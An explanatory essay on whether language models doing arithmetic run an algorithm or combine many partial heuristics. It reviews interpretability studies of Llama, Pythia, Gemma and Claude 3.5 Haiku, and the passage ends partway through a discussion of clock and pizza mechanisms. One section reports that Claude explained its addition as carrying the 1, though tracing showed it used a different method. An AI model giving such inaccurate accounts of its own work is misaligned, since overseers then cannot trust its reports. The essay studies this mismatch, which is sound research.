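# Whether an ensemble of learned heuristics counts as executing a reasoning algorithm

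## What is the difference between a heuristic, a lookup table and an algorithm?

A large language model learns from a great deal of text to predict what comes next. It can add even though nobody writes the rules of arithmetic into it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company released in 2024, correctly adds 36 and 59. Researchers traced the activity inside the model and found parallel paths, with no carrying of digits. One path approximates the sum, another determines its exact last digit, and together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1.

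Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks call a mechanism of this kind a "bag of heuristics". It consists of many simple rules that each cover only part of the problem and together contribute to one answer. People who accept the same experimental results still disagree about whether such an ensemble executes an algorithm and whether what it does is reasoning. Some of that disagreement is about what the words mean, so this section begins with definitions.

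Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation even on short prompts, so its failure to find carrying doesn't prove there is none. Other models may also add in a way closer to the school method. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate pathways for separate digit positions in Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2.

### What a correct answer shows

Before researchers could examine a model's internal workings, they had to infer its method from its answers. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown, Mann and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a few worked examples and then tested it on addition. It got 100% of two-digit additions right, 80.2% of three-digit ones, about a quarter of four-digit ones and roughly a tenth of five-digit ones. To check whether it had memorised the answers, they searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions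 and found 17. They also noticed that the model often failed to carry a 1, and took this as a sign that it was "actually attempting to perform the relevant computation rather than memorizing a table".

The search is decent evidence against memorised problems, at least in the two formats the team looked for. The argument from errors is weaker than it looked in 2020. Someone who forgets the carry in 36 + 59 writes 85, but a mechanism that never carries can also produce 85 if its rough estimate is a little low and its last digit is right. An answer that is ten too low could therefore come from either process. Brown and colleagues also considered only computation and a lookup table, which left out the possibility that later work found.

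Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, describe the general problem as one of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A sum is a fair test of whether a child has learned column addition because teachers know roughly how children get sums right. Nobody has that background knowledge about a language model, which may reach the same answers by other means. A score on a reasoning benchmark is therefore evidence of what the model can get right, but only indirect evidence of how it does so.

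Millière and Buckner point out that this evidence supports either view. Linguists have long separated competence (what a system can do in principle) from performance (what it does under given conditions), and they attribute many human errors to slips of memory or attention rather than to a lack of competence. GPT-3's decline on longer sums might mean that it had no general procedure, or that it had one and executed it badly. We can't tell which from the scores alone, because a pupil who knows the procedure but slips once in every twenty columns will also get more long sums wrong than short ones.

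### A table and a procedure

A lookup table for two-digit addition stores 10,000 separate entries, one for each pair from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99. The entry for 36 + 59 is 95. The table doesn't use that entry to answer 36 + 58 or any other problem, so changing it to 12 would leave the other 9,999 answers the same.

Column addition works from right to left. In 36 + 59 the units give 6 + 9 = 15, so write 5 and carry 1; the tens give 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, so write 9. The answer is 95. For numbers of any length, let aᵢ and bᵢ be the digits in column i, counting from the right, and let cᵢ be the carry into that column, with no carry into the rightmost one. Then the digit to write, sᵢ, and the next carry are:

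```
sᵢ   = the last digit of (aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ)
cᵢ₊₁ = 1 if aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ is 10 or more, otherwise 0
```

After the last column, any remaining carry goes in front. This method is an algorithm, meaning a finite procedure, stated for a whole class of inputs, in which each step determines the next.

Both the table and the procedure rely on memory. A pupil who adds in columns has memorised the hundred sums of single digits and consults that small table in every column. The difference is that the procedure reuses its parts. The stored fact 6 + 9 = 15 is used in 36 + 59, 46 + 19 and 1,006 + 2,009, so a pupil who misremembers it as 14 will get all three wrong. Damage to a shared part therefore spoils many answers in a predictable way, whereas damage to one entry of the big table spoils only one. Much of the experimental work on language models relies on this difference.

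A lookup table and an algorithm also differ in how they grow. A table for adding n-digit numbers needs 10²ⁿ entries, which is a million for three digits and 10²⁰ for ten, whereas column addition only repeats the same two lines once more for each extra digit. Scott Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), discusses the same contrast for conversation. If people exchange only a limited amount of information before they judge one another to be conscious, a finite table could in principle hold every possible conversation along with the right reply, and so behave perfectly. A sceptic can still object that the table's size grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) gives a figure of 10⁴⁰⁰ entries for conversations of 100 words over a vocabulary of 10,000.

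A lookup table for two-digit sums needs only 10,000 entries, which is few for a model with billions of adjustable numbers, so the storage required is little reason to rule one out. A network can be pushed towards pure memorisation. *Arithmetic with Language Models* (2023) includes a control in which a small network had to learn addition problems paired with random answers, which it could do only by memorising every pair because no rule connected the problems to the answers. Real addition can be learned in more than one way, and researchers have to examine a model's internal computations to find out which one it uses.

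### Three meanings of "heuristic"

In psychology, a heuristic is a mental shortcut. *Heuristic decision making* (Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier, 2011) defines heuristics as efficient cognitive processes that "ignore part of the information". For example, someone might judge how common burglaries are by how easily examples come to mind. *Heuristics, History of* (Hertwig and Pachur, 2015) traces the word's bad reputation to the work of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky from the 1970s on, which revealed such shortcuts through the systematic errors they cause. Gerd Gigerenzer's school has disputed that reputation since the 1990s, with evidence that a simple rule can predict better than a complex one when information is scarce. So even within psychology, calling a method a heuristic doesn't settle whether it is a poor one.

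Computer scientists use "heuristic" to mean a method without a guarantee. Valiant (2026), in *Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models*, gives the example of compilers, the programs that translate code for a machine. A compiler may need to determine whether a piece of code will ever stop. No procedure can decide this in every case, so compilers use methods that often work. Valiant considers the use of a heuristic principled when we can define exactly what we want and have some reason to believe that we cannot have it in all cases. Heuristics in this sense are themselves algorithms, and Valiant writes of "heuristic algorithms". There would be little reason to use one for addition, because an exact method exists that takes little computation.

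In interpretability research, "heuristic" has a newer and narrower meaning. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) use the word for single units inside a model that respond to a pattern in the numbers and favour some answers over others. One such unit becomes active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and makes answers in that range more likely. They conclude that the models they studied do arithmetic by "neither robust algorithms nor memorization".

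A heuristic of this sort can be right in every case. The rule "if both numbers are odd, favour even answers" holds for every sum, but it doesn't determine which even number is the answer. A mental shortcut, by contrast, produces a whole judgement by itself, and that judgement may be wrong.

Many loose arguments about language models switch between these meanings. One concludes that a model's arithmetic is a kind of guesswork because the model adds by heuristics and heuristics are error-prone shortcuts. This doesn't follow, because the first premise is about units that respond to patterns and the second is about human judgement. Whether the combined rules are reliable remains to be tested. Another argument concludes that models reason much as people do because both use heuristics, but a juror's rule of thumb and a unit that favours answers between 150 and 180 have little in common beyond the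 name. From here on, "heuristic" without qualification has the interpretability sense.

### The parts of a model and how researchers test them

Nikankin and colleagues use the prompt "226 – 68 =" as their running example, which we can follow through Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta. The model first splits the text into *tokens*, the units it reads and writes. It treats any whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so this prompt has four: 226, the minus sign, 68 and the equals sign. The model then turns each token into a long list of numbers, which passes through a series of processing stages called *layers*.

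The list at each token's position builds up from layer to layer, and researchers call this running total the *residual stream*. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) compares it to a shared memory, because each layer adds to it rather than overwriting it. A much later layer can still use what an early layer wrote about 68.

Two kinds of component read from and write to the stream. An *attention head* moves information between positions. In the example, one head may copy information about 226 to the position of the equals sign, where the answer has to appear. An *MLP neuron* (multilayer perceptron) works at one position, where it responds to a pattern in the stream and adds to the stream in proportion to that response. At the end, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a *logit*, and a higher logit means a likelier next token. The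 unit for results between 150 and 180 is an MLP neuron that slightly raises the logits of the numbers in that range, including the correct answer, 158.

A *circuit* is the subset of components that produces the model's behaviour on a given task, such as subtraction. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes it as a graph whose nodes are heads and MLP blocks, with an edge wherever one component takes another's output as input. It warns that individual neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things, so a circuit's boundaries may not match the real functional divisions in the network.

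Researchers can test what a component contributes by switching it off, which is called *ablation*. If the 150-to-180 neuron matters, ablating it should make the model worse at 226 – 68 but not at 21 + 17. Nikankin and colleagues ablate a component by replacing its activity with its average over many arithmetic prompts. Millière and Buckner caution that networks spread information over many neurons, so removing one can disrupt more than the function the researcher meant to test.

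*Patching* copies activity from one run of the model into another. *MURANO* (2026), a paper on software for such experiments, describes the basic method, which is to take the activity that one input produces, insert it at the same place during a run on another input, and measure how the output changes. For instance, a researcher records one component's activity during "21 + 17 =" and inserts it during "226 – 68 =". If 38 becomes more likely and 158 less likely, the component carries something the answer depends on. Patching can also restore an answer, as in an example from Millière and Buckner where activity from a prompt about the capital of France, inserted into a run about Germany, brings back "Paris".

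### Two questions

Ablation and patching can show which parts of a model matter and how they affect one another. This is direct evidence about whether the model is executing an algorithm, but only indirect evidence about whether it is reasoning, because answering the first question doesn't answer the second. A pocket calculator executes an algorithm for addition, but few people would say that it reasons. A juror who weighs conflicting testimony is clearly reasoning, though nobody can write down the procedure.

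Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, draws a similar distinction, asking whether the algorithms that language models implement process internal representations of features of the world or the text, or merely look things up in a table. Yetman argues that the models do process such representations, at least in part. Yetman leaves open whether this amounts to thought or understanding, but grants that the kind of algorithm a model implements has consequences for that question.

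The second question is also difficult because "reasoning" has no agreed definition. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, finds that most definitions describe thinking about something logically and systematically to reach a conclusion, and argues that language models don't qualify because nothing in their design or training enforces logical consistency. But Højer also cites a survey that includes "informal reasoning", which relies on intuition, experience and common sense. This informal definition hardly excludes an ensemble of partial rules, which has difficulty meeting the stricter one.

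On the classical view, reasoning is the application of structure-sensitive rules to structured symbols, so an ensemble of heuristics reasons only if it amounts to such rules at some level of description. On implementation-based accounts, a system executes an algorithm if its internal states depend on one another as the algorithm's steps do, even if its parts are untidy. A graded account treats reasoning as a matter of degree, depending for instance on how general and reliable the system is. A pure lookup table would then rank near the bottom, and an ensemble of heuristics somewhere above it.

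*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* places lookup tables at the bottom of a numerical scale, though the scale measures intelligence rather than reasoning. A table with m entries of b bits each scores log₂ m / (mb), so larger tables score lower. A table for two-digit addition needs 10,000 entries of eight bits each, enough to store any sum up to 198. It scores about 0.00017, even though every sum in it is correct.

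## What happens inside a language model when it does arithmetic?

Nikankin and colleagues investigated whether language models do arithmetic with something like a lookup table, something like the column method, or neither. They examined Llama 3 8B, the larger Llama 3 70B, and two older open models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They gave the models no extra training in arithmetic because they wanted to see what general training on text produces alone.

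Every prompt had four tokens, in the form "226 – 68 =". Both numbers were between 0 and 300, the operation was addition, subtraction, multiplication or division (rounded down, so 45 ÷ 4 is 11), and the answer had to fit into a single token. The model therefore had to give a *direct answer*, with no written steps.

### Where the calculation takes place

The team first used patching to find the components that matter, copying one component's output at a time from a prompt such as "21 + 17 =" into the run on "226 – 68 =". Let r be the right answer (158), r′ the answer to the other prompt (38), P a probability before the patch and P* the same probability after it. The effect of the component is then:

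```
E = ½ × [ (P*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′)  +  (P(r) − P*(r)) / P*(r) ]
```

If a patch halves the probability of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4 and doubles that of 38 from 0.01 to 0.02, both terms equal 1, and so does E. If a component has nothing to do with the sum, its score is close to 0. The team averaged each component's score over many prompts.

Very few attention heads scored highly. In Llama 3 8B, addition, subtraction and division need six heads each, while multiplication needs 20. Three heads take part in all four operations. One copies the first number to the position of the equals sign, another copies the operator there, and the third copies the second number. They seem only to move information. When the researchers blocked information from flowing into a number's position from other positions, the circuit performed as well as before, so each head must be passing on information about only one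 token.

The calculation happens in the MLP layers. The first MLP layer processes each number separately and registers some of its properties. For example, one neuron responds to numbers above 100 and another to numbers that end in 8. After the attention heads bring this information together at the equals sign, the MLP layers in the second half of the model produce the answer. The team confirmed this location by training simple classifiers to read the answer from the residual stream, which succeeded only at the last position and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

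To check that they had found the whole circuit, the researchers replaced everything outside it with average activity and measured how much of the right answer's logit remained. They call this measure *faithfulness* and scale it so that 0 is the result of averaging out every component and 1 is the result of the intact model. The circuit in Llama 3 8B scored 0.96 on average, with multiplication lowest at 0.90. Faithfulness measures how strongly the circuit supports the right token on prompts that the full model already answers correctly, so a score of 0.96 doesn't mean that the circuit alone gets 96% of problems right.

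Patching single neurons narrowed the search further. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, roughly 1.5% of the total, are enough for high faithfulness. This makes 3,200 neurons for each operation, around 45% of which are unique to that operation.

### Which rules fire for 226 – 68

The researchers then plotted how strongly each of these neurons responds to every pair of numbers, on a grid with the first number up the side and the second along the bottom. A neuron that responds to a range of first numbers appears as a horizontal band, and one that responds to a range of differences as a diagonal stripe. They also worked out which number tokens each neuron favours when it is active. For example, one addition neuron in the last layer responds to sums in the 250s, and the ten tokens it favours most are the numbers from 250 to 259. A subtraction neuron that responds when the two numbers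 are equal favours 0.

The team drew up a list of heuristic types from many such plots. Some neurons respond when an operand or the result lies in a certain range or leaves a certain remainder on division. Others respond to a pattern of digits, such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place. Two types are rarer. Neurons of one type respond when the operands are identical, and neurons of the other, found only in division, promote a small set of unrelated results. To test whether a neuron matches a rule, the researchers listed all the problems the rule covers, took the same number of problems on which the neuron is most active, and counted the overlap. For rules that promote answers directly, they weighted the neuron's activity by how strongly it promotes the right answer. They labelled the neuron with the rule if the overlap was at least 60%, and a neuron could receive several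 labels. This method classified 91% of the top neurons.

Nikankin and colleagues show three rules at work on 226 – 68 = 158. One neuron responds when the result is between 150 and 180, and another when it ends in 8. A third depends only on the second number and responds when its remainder on division by 50 is between 5 and 25. It fires here because 68 leaves a remainder of 18. The researchers call the first two *direct* heuristics, because they make particular answers more likely, and the third *indirect*, because it supplies information to later neurons.

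The two direct rules don't settle the answer, since 158, 168 and 178 all satisfy both. Further rules have to separate them. The table adds an invented one, of a kind the researchers did look for, which favours results between 130 and 160:

| Candidate | 150 to 180 | Ends in 8 | 130 to 160 (invented) | Rules in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | no | yes | yes | 2 |
| 155 | yes | no | yes | 2 |
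| 158 | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| 168 | yes | yes | no | 2 |

158 is the only number that all three rules favour, though no single rule picks it out. In the real model, many more neurons contribute, by unequal amounts. Each raises the logit of the right token a little, and their combined effect gives that token the highest logit.

Nikankin and colleagues describe the mechanism as an unordered combination of heuristics. This description fits the direct heuristics, whose contributions add up, but it fits the indirect ones less well, because an indirect heuristic can only help if it acts before the neurons that use its output. So the mechanism has at least a little internal order, although nothing in it resembles working through columns of digits from right to left.

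### What happens when researchers remove rules

A neuron may respond to a pattern without affecting the answer, so the team ran two ablation experiments. In the first, they removed one heuristic at a time by setting all its neurons to zero, then tested the model on 100 problems to which the heuristic applied and 100 to which it didn't. The model had previously got all of these problems right. Across the four operations, accuracy on the problems the heuristic covered fell by 29 points on average, from 95%.

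Ablating the neurons labelled with a rule left average accuracy on addition at 56% for problems the rule covered and 86% for those it didn't. For multiplication, the figures were closer, at 80% and 89%. The ablation therefore did more damage to the problems the rule covered, but accuracy also fell on the others. This suggests that the neurons do more than their labels describe, especially in multiplication.

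A damaged lookup table would not fail in this way. Column subtraction would fail selectively if it lost a step, but on different problems. A pupil who couldn't borrow would still get 68 – 26 right but not 226 – 68. No step of column subtraction treats results between 150 and 180 differently from other results, so no damage to it would affect only those problems. Which problems fail together is therefore better evidence for the bag of heuristics than how far accuracy drops.

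Removing one rule left most answers intact, and Nikankin and colleagues offer two reasons. Some neurons don't fire on every problem their rule covers, so they contribute less than one would expect from their label. Each problem also draws on several unrelated rules, so the others may still produce the right answer after one is removed.

The second experiment tested this redundancy by removing many heuristics at once. For each problem, the researchers used the two numbers and the correct result to predict which heuristics should apply, then ablated the neurons that best fitted those heuristics. Accuracy fell much further than when they ablated the same number of neurons from heuristics that didn't apply. This is the stronger of the two tests because they chose the neurons from the labels, without first measuring which ones mattered for that problem. The effect appeared in all four models and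 was clearest in the two Llamas.

### Why some answers are wrong

Llama 3 8B correctly answered 97% of additions in this range, 96% of subtractions, 92% of divisions and 84% of multiplications. The team compared 50 problems it got right with 50 it got wrong. On average, more heuristic neurons applied to the problems it got wrong, so a lack of suitable rules does not seem to explain the errors. However, the heuristic neurons' combined support for the correct token was slightly weaker on those problems.

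This is modest evidence, since the sample was small and the difference slight. The comparison also measured support only for the correct answer. Even when the correct answer has moderate support, the model can choose a wrong answer that has more, so support for wrong answers would need to be measured separately. Still, the result fits a mechanism in which the model errs because its heuristics together give slightly more support to a wrong answer, even if no single step has gone wrong.

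Such a mechanism can be reliable. Llama 3 70B, in which Nikankin and colleagues found the same kind of circuit, got 99% of subtractions and 99% of multiplications right, but only 73% of divisions. They suggest that its size and more modern training may have given it a more developed set of heuristics than the two older models have.

### How the rules develop during training

A network might begin by memorising answers and later switch to using rules. To look for such a change, the team studied Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published copies saved at many stages of training. They analysed the copies from every 10,000 steps between step 23,000 and the final step, 143,000.

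The final set of heuristic neurons built up gradually, with some present in the earliest version and more appearing in each later one. At every stage, the neurons that would survive to the end accounted for most of the heuristics' total contribution, 79% on average. Removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage, which makes a second, competing mechanism unlikely.

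Even at the end of training, Pythia got only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right. Its 75% score on division overstates its ability, because half of the permitted division problems have the answer 0. The team studied only problems the model answered correctly, so they traced the development of a small and partial skill. They also couldn't see what happened before step 23,000, when an early period of memorisation would be most likely. A model that ends up far better at arithmetic may develop differently.

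### Rough size and last digit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers, unlike Nikankin's team, trained a *replacement model*. It imitates the original model's MLP layers with 30 million units called *features*, which are easier to interpret than neurons. They traced which features affect which others on a given prompt, then tested the resulting diagram by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

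For 36 + 59, the diagram shows two main paths. On the approximate path, features for adding a number near 57 lead to a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which leads to a feature for sums near 92. The exact path tracks only last digits. On it, a feature for adding a number ending in 9 activates a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths favour 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

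Much of this resembles what Nikankin and colleagues found. "Near 92" and "ends in 5" play the same roles here as "between 150 and 180" and "ends in 8" in the Llama subtraction. The two teams used different tools on models from different companies, so their similar findings are less likely to be artifacts of either method.

Lindsey and colleagues call the unit that joins 6 and 9 a "lookup table" feature. The model uses it for many problems, as a pupil uses memorised sums of single digits, and they found it active even in texts without a plus sign. In a table of astronomical measurements where each observation lasted 38 or 39 minutes, the feature was active where the model had to predict that an observation starting at minute 6 ended at minute 45. It was also active in a financial table whose cost column rises by a regular amount.

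Their most surprising case is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the next item is the year of publication. The year before the journal was founded was 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995, and predicting that year involves the same sum, 36 + 59. When the team replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, whose sum ends in 8, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

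The model reuses a shared part, and in that respect it resembles a pupil adding in columns more than a large table of answers. But in the paths that Lindsey and colleagues traced, the model doesn't carry a 1 as the pupil would. It uses 6 + 9 only to get the last digit, and it gets the tens from the rough estimate.

The model can also use a sum as a step towards something else. Given the expression (4 + 5) * 3, it correctly produced 27. The features for 4 + 5 pushed it towards answering "9", but they also activated features that used the 9 as an intermediate value when the context showed that a multiplication was still to come. Lindsey and colleagues treat their diagram of this process as suggestive. If it is right, the model can chain at least two operations internally, using the output of one as the input to the next.

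Claude's explanation, in which it carried the 1, doesn't match any of this. Lindsey and colleagues traced the answer 95 again in the conversation where they asked for the explanation and found the same features as before, so the model doesn't seem to switch to the school method when an explanation will follow. They think the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while its way of adding developed separately because it helped predict the right number. Claude's explanation is therefore poor evidence of how it adds.

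The researchers acknowledge that the study also has a selection problem. Their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to present cases that worked. They offer these cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist in this model, but the cases don't show how often the model uses them, or whether it would add two six-digit numbers the same way it adds 36 + 59.

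### Does the mechanism change with the problem?

Someone who knows the column method uses it for both four-digit and eight-digit numbers. In *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024) asked whether Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, also uses the same method for numbers of different lengths. They divided addition problems into 64 classes by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight, and looked for the circuit the model uses for each class.

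They call a model *algorithmically stable* across a set of tasks if its circuits for any two of them differ by no more than a chosen amount. In symbols, if alg(m, t) is the smallest circuit that explains how model m does task t, and ρ measures the distance between two circuits, then m is stable when

```
ρ(alg(m, t), alg(m, t′)) ≤ ε    for every pair of tasks t and t′
```

If the circuits for two tasks lie further apart, there is an *algorithmic phase transition* between the tasks. Some transitions are desirable, since a model should treat addition and division differently. But Sun and colleagues regard a transition between two kinds of addition as a sign that the model has failed to learn a general method.

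Gemma was less accurate on longer numbers. It did better when the longer number came first, though order should make no difference when adding in columns. Its circuits fell into three groups: problems with equally long numbers, problems in which one number has a single digit, and the rest. For equally long numbers, the influential attention heads were mostly in later layers. When one number had a single digit, they formed one cluster early in the model and another late. For the remaining problems, the model seemed to use parts of both circuits. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model uses substantially different computations for closely related sums.

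Sun and colleagues' method doesn't quite support this. They compared only attention heads, because they assumed that heads do any algorithmic work and MLP layers mostly retrieve facts. Nikankin and colleagues found nearly the reverse in the four models they studied, where heads moved the numbers to the final position and MLP neurons computed the answer. If Gemma is similar, Sun and colleagues may have largely observed a change in how the model moves digits between positions. Longer numbers can take up more tokens, so we should expect some change of this kind even if the calculation stays the same. Sun and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary and leave open which algorithm the model uses in each group.

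Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, directly examined the MLP neurons in Llama 3 8B and two smaller related models, with 3 billion and 1 billion parameters. They presented each problem in symbols, as a word problem and as Python code, keeping the numbers the same. The models' accuracy varied considerably with the form. From a set of 2,520 multiplication problems, Llama 3 8B solved 97% in code, 75% in symbols and 65% in words.

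For each form, the researchers ranked the neurons by their effect on the answer, following Nikankin's approach, and then looked for those that ranked highly in all three. The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and declined as less important neurons were included, which suggests a common core surrounded by neurons more specific to one form. When they kept 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer and replaced the activations of all other late MLP neurons with their averages, the model could still add and subtract almost as well as before. Performance collapsed when they removed the shared neurons, but removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

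Naganna and colleagues then considered problems that a model solved in one form and failed in another. They copied the activity of the shared neurons at the final position from the successful run into the failed run. Copying about 50 neurons per layer repaired over 97% of failed additions and subtractions, and 80–85% of failed multiplications. Results for division were less consistent. Copying the activity of random neurons repaired almost nothing. They conclude that the failures come mostly from the state of a shared circuit, and that the model isn't using a separate circuit for each form.

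There is good evidence that the neurons are shared. The repair figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the copied activity comes from a run that got the right answer for the same two numbers. In Llama 3 8B, the shared neurons lie in layer 16 and above, and a simple classifier can usually read the answer from the residual stream by layer 19. Some of the copied activity may therefore carry the finished answer from one run to the other. The repair shows that the model can use this activity whatever the form of the question, but not that the failed run had attempted the same calculation and made a mistake.

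Naganna and colleagues also checked whether a shared neuron follows the same rules in every form. They sorted its labels into families, such as rules about the range of the result or about the digits of an operand. Only 30.6% of the shared neurons had exactly the same families in all three forms, although this is far more than chance would produce. Partial agreement was much higher. For any two forms, the families in common averaged about three quarters of all those assigned in either. Addition was the most consistent, with 54% exact agreement, and multiplication the least, with 20%. So the same neurons take part in every form, but either what they respond to shifts somewhat or the labels are too crude to show what stays the same.

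The results of Sun's team and Naganna's team are compatible, since Sun's team varied the length of the numbers and compared attention heads, while Naganna's team varied the wording and compared MLP neurons. Naganna's team cites Mamidanna and colleagues (2025), who found a sparse set of attention connections that brings the numbers to the last position in direct arithmetic but fails on word problems and code. A model may well bring the numbers together in different ways and then apply many of the same rules to them. Naganna's team used only answers below 1,000, so we don't know whether the model would apply those rules to eight-digit numbers.

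*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) provides wider evidence from five models, including three from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and the same Gemma model that Sun's team used. The models used similar circuits for short calculations such as 2 * 1 + 3 whether these were written in numerals or in number words, but different circuits for spelling out the expression in words without calculating it. Kisako and colleagues infer that the circuit depends mainly on what the task requires and much less on its vocabulary. However, their maps show connections between whole heads and MLP blocks, so they can't confirm that the Qwen models contain neurons of the kind Nikankin and colleagues described.

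### How far the findings reach

Nikankin and colleagues concede that they defined the heuristic types by eye, naming patterns they recognised in plots and then searching for more of the same. They chose the 60% threshold by estimating the false matches by hand. The 9% of important neurons that fitted no type showed no pattern a person could easily identify, and may follow rules nobody has thought to look for. The labels can also be imprecise. For example, a neuron that responds to numbers from 105 to 205 counts as a detector for 100 to 200.

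Removing neurons by label makes the model worse at the problems those labels predict, so the labels capture something about what the neurons do. But the ablations don't establish that a list of separate rules is the best description of what the neurons do together. A more unified account might explain the same responses, and some researchers have proposed one in which such neurons work with numbers represented as points on circles.

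Nikankin and colleagues' second concession is that the same analysis could lead to a different conclusion for a model that reads numbers one digit at a time. All four models read a number such as 226 as a single token, whereas the column method needs separate digits. A model that reads 2, 2 and 6 separately might learn something closer to the school procedure. Whole-number tokens don't prevent a model from handling digits separately, though. *Modular Arithmetic* found a pathway for each digit position in several models, including Llama 3, and many of the rules Nikankin and colleagues found refer to single digits of the result.

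All of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. GPT-J dates from 2021, and Claude 3.5 Haiku was a lightweight model even when Anthropic released it. The later studies extended the findings to new kinds of question and, more loosely, to new model families, but neither Naganna's nor Kisako's team examined a model with more than about 8 billion parameters. These studies don't establish how the strongest current models add, let alone what they do when they can write out their steps.

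Transformers, the kind of network that underlies all the models above, can also learn an exact method for addition when their training is designed for that purpose. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained one to add whole numbers of a given length. They worked out the algorithm it had learned and verified both the algorithm and the circuit that implements it, including the rare edge cases, with no known failures. General training on text rewards good predictions of the next token, and a large enough collection of partial rules may produce those as well as an exact method would.

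## Can many partial rules together amount to an exact method?

Nikankin and colleagues found neurons that favour results in a certain range or with a certain last digit, and Lindsey and colleagues traced two paths of this kind behind Claude's answer to 36 + 59. None of these rules gives the answer alone, but together they could still form an exact method.

Suppose one rule places the sum of 36 and 59 between 88 and 97, inclusive, and another fixes its last digit as 5. Only 95 satisfies both. Any range of ten consecutive whole numbers would leave just one candidate, because it contains each last digit exactly once. A range of twenty, such as 83 to 102, would leave both 85 and 95 as possible answers.

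To state the general condition, let f(x) be the right answer to problem x, and let Sᵢ(x) be the set of answers that rule i permits. The rules are jointly exact over a range of problems when

```
S₁(x) ∩ S₂(x) ∩ … ∩ Sₖ(x) = { f(x) }    for every x in the range
```

For partial rules to amount to an exact method together, no rule may exclude the right answer, and at least one rule must exclude each wrong one. This must hold for every problem in the range, so a few successes on problems like 36 + 59 can't establish it.

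Rough rules can meet this condition without any carrying. One rule estimates the sum by rounding each number to the nearest multiple of 5 and adding the results. Rounding moves a number by at most 2, so the estimate is at most 4 away from the true sum. A second rule separately finds the last digit of the sum, and the answer is the number nearest to the estimate that ends in that digit. For 32 + 57, the estimate is 30 + 55 = 85 and the last digit is 9, so the answer is 89, which is nearer than 79. The method always works because every other number with the right last digit is at least 6 away from the estimate. Rounding to the nearest 10 instead can fail. For 34 + 54, it gives 30 + 50 = 80, and the nearest number ending in 8 is 78, which is ten too low.

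Such a pair of rules is therefore exact only if the size estimate is always close enough. An error of 4 is harmless, but an error of 6 gives the wrong answer. For six-digit numbers, the estimate would have to be just as close in absolute terms, unless further rules determined more of the digits.

The rules inside a language model only raise or lower logits, so together they amount to an exact method if the right answer has the highest total for every problem. The model can then answer correctly even if one rule is mistaken, but when the right answer leads by very little, a small amount of noise can change the result.

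### Adding with remainders

A last digit is the remainder on division by 10. The Chinese Remainder Theorem gives a condition under which remainders alone identify a number. If two divisors share no common factor, each pair of remainders belongs to exactly one number below their product. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, illustrate it with 7 and 13, whose product is 91:

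```
c ≡ 3  (mod 7)     c is one of 3, 10, 17, 24, 31, …
c ≡ 10 (mod 13)    c is one of 10, 23, 36, 49, …
so c ≡ 10 (mod 91)
```

("Mod 7" means that only the remainder on division by 7 counts.) The only number below 91 on both lists is 10.

Remainders can also be added separately for each divisor. For example, 50 + 51 is 101, or 10 mod 91. Divided by 7, the two numbers leave 1 and 2, which add up to 3. Divided by 13, they leave 11 and 12, which add up to 23, or 10 mod 13. Only 10, among the numbers from 0 to 90, has remainders 3 and 10. Neither calculation uses the other's result. This is an algorithm by any ordinary definition, even though its parts run in parallel and each one only narrows down the answer.

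The condition about common factors matters. For example, remainders for 2 and 10 identify a number only up to multiples of 10, because the last digit already determines whether the number is odd.

### Clocks and pizzas

Small networks that learn nothing except modular addition, (a + b) mod n, do something similar. They place each number on a circle:

```
E(a) = ( cos(2πfa/n), sin(2πfa/n) )
```

Here the frequency f is the number of times the sequence from 0 to n − 1 winds around the circle. A network usually uses several frequencies at once, each with its own circle.

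In 2023 two teams gave different accounts of what happens next. Nanda and colleagues described a mechanism that adds the angles, much as one turns a clock hand by a places and then by b more. Zhong and colleagues named this the "clock" and reported that some networks use a "pizza" instead, which takes the average of the two points:

```
clock:  ( cos(2πf(a+b)/n), sin(2πf(a+b)/n) )
pizza:  ½ × ( E(a) + E(b) )
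```

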